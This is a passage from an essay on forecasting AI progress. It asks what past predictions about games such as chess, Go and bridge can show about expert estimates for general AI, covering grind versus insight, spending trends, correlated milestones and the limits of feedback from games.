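Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight helps explain when trends work. Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, while insight depends on new ideas and its timing is much harder to predict. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Progress in chess after 1980 was largely grind, since faster chips brought most of the improvement. Go also needed new methods, and the trend in Go programs' ranks could not show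 when someone would find them.

More spending can also change a trend suddenly, as when DeepMind put a large team on Go. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that a training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A forecaster who extends a trend in AI performance is also predicting that spending will keep growing at roughly the same rate.

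### How many cases there really are

People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly, so the famous examples make forecasters look worse than they were. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years and flew two years later. One reader objected that such examples are cherry-picked, and noted that five years before the moon landing, it had looked only a few years away. The essay's author agreed that people who followed computer chess could have predicted that it would pass the human level before 2000.

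The essay's main argument is that someone who says the future of AI is too uncertain to predict cannot also be sure that general AI is at least 50 years away. Uncertainty should make both early and late dates more plausible. This argument does not depend on famous examples.

The game milestones are also not independent of one another. Chess, checkers and Othello programs used similar search methods, and AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi with a single method. If forecasters underestimate a method, they are likely to be wrong about every game it suits. Suppose 15 milestones fall into three families of five, and errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5. They then provide about as much information as

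15 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5

independent cases. The correlation is only a guess, but any positive figure reduces the number.

### The case for and against using games

The game record is useful mainly because it contains many dated forecasts with clear outcomes, which are rare in AI. Some of its lessons also apply outside games. Hubert Dreyfus treated the weakness of 1965 chess programs as a limit on all digital computers. In 2025, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists similarly argued that the current type of AI lacked the creativity to solve Millennium problems. A forecaster who knows the history of chess and Go will be slower to treat the weaknesses of existing systems as limits on later ones.

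The best reason against applying these errors to forecasts of general AI is that much ordinary work lacks the quick, clear feedback that games provide. Games have fixed rules, and a program can play millions of them and learn from each result. Mathematics shares some of this advantage, since a computer can check a formal proof. But it may take months to find out whether a business decision was good, and people may still disagree. Success at games and mathematics may therefore make general AI look closer than it is.

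A good record on short-term questions does not solve this problem, because someone who predicted every game milestone correctly might be no better than anyone else at predicting general AI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions so far and their views on long-term risks.

The game record also does not provide a usable correction for experts' dates. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected general AI in 2050, a wait of 24 years, assuming it arrives this century. If the experts are as wrong as Hut was about Go, the wait will be about four and a half years, until around 2030. If they are as wrong as Martel was about bridge, it will be at least 109 years, until 2135 or later.
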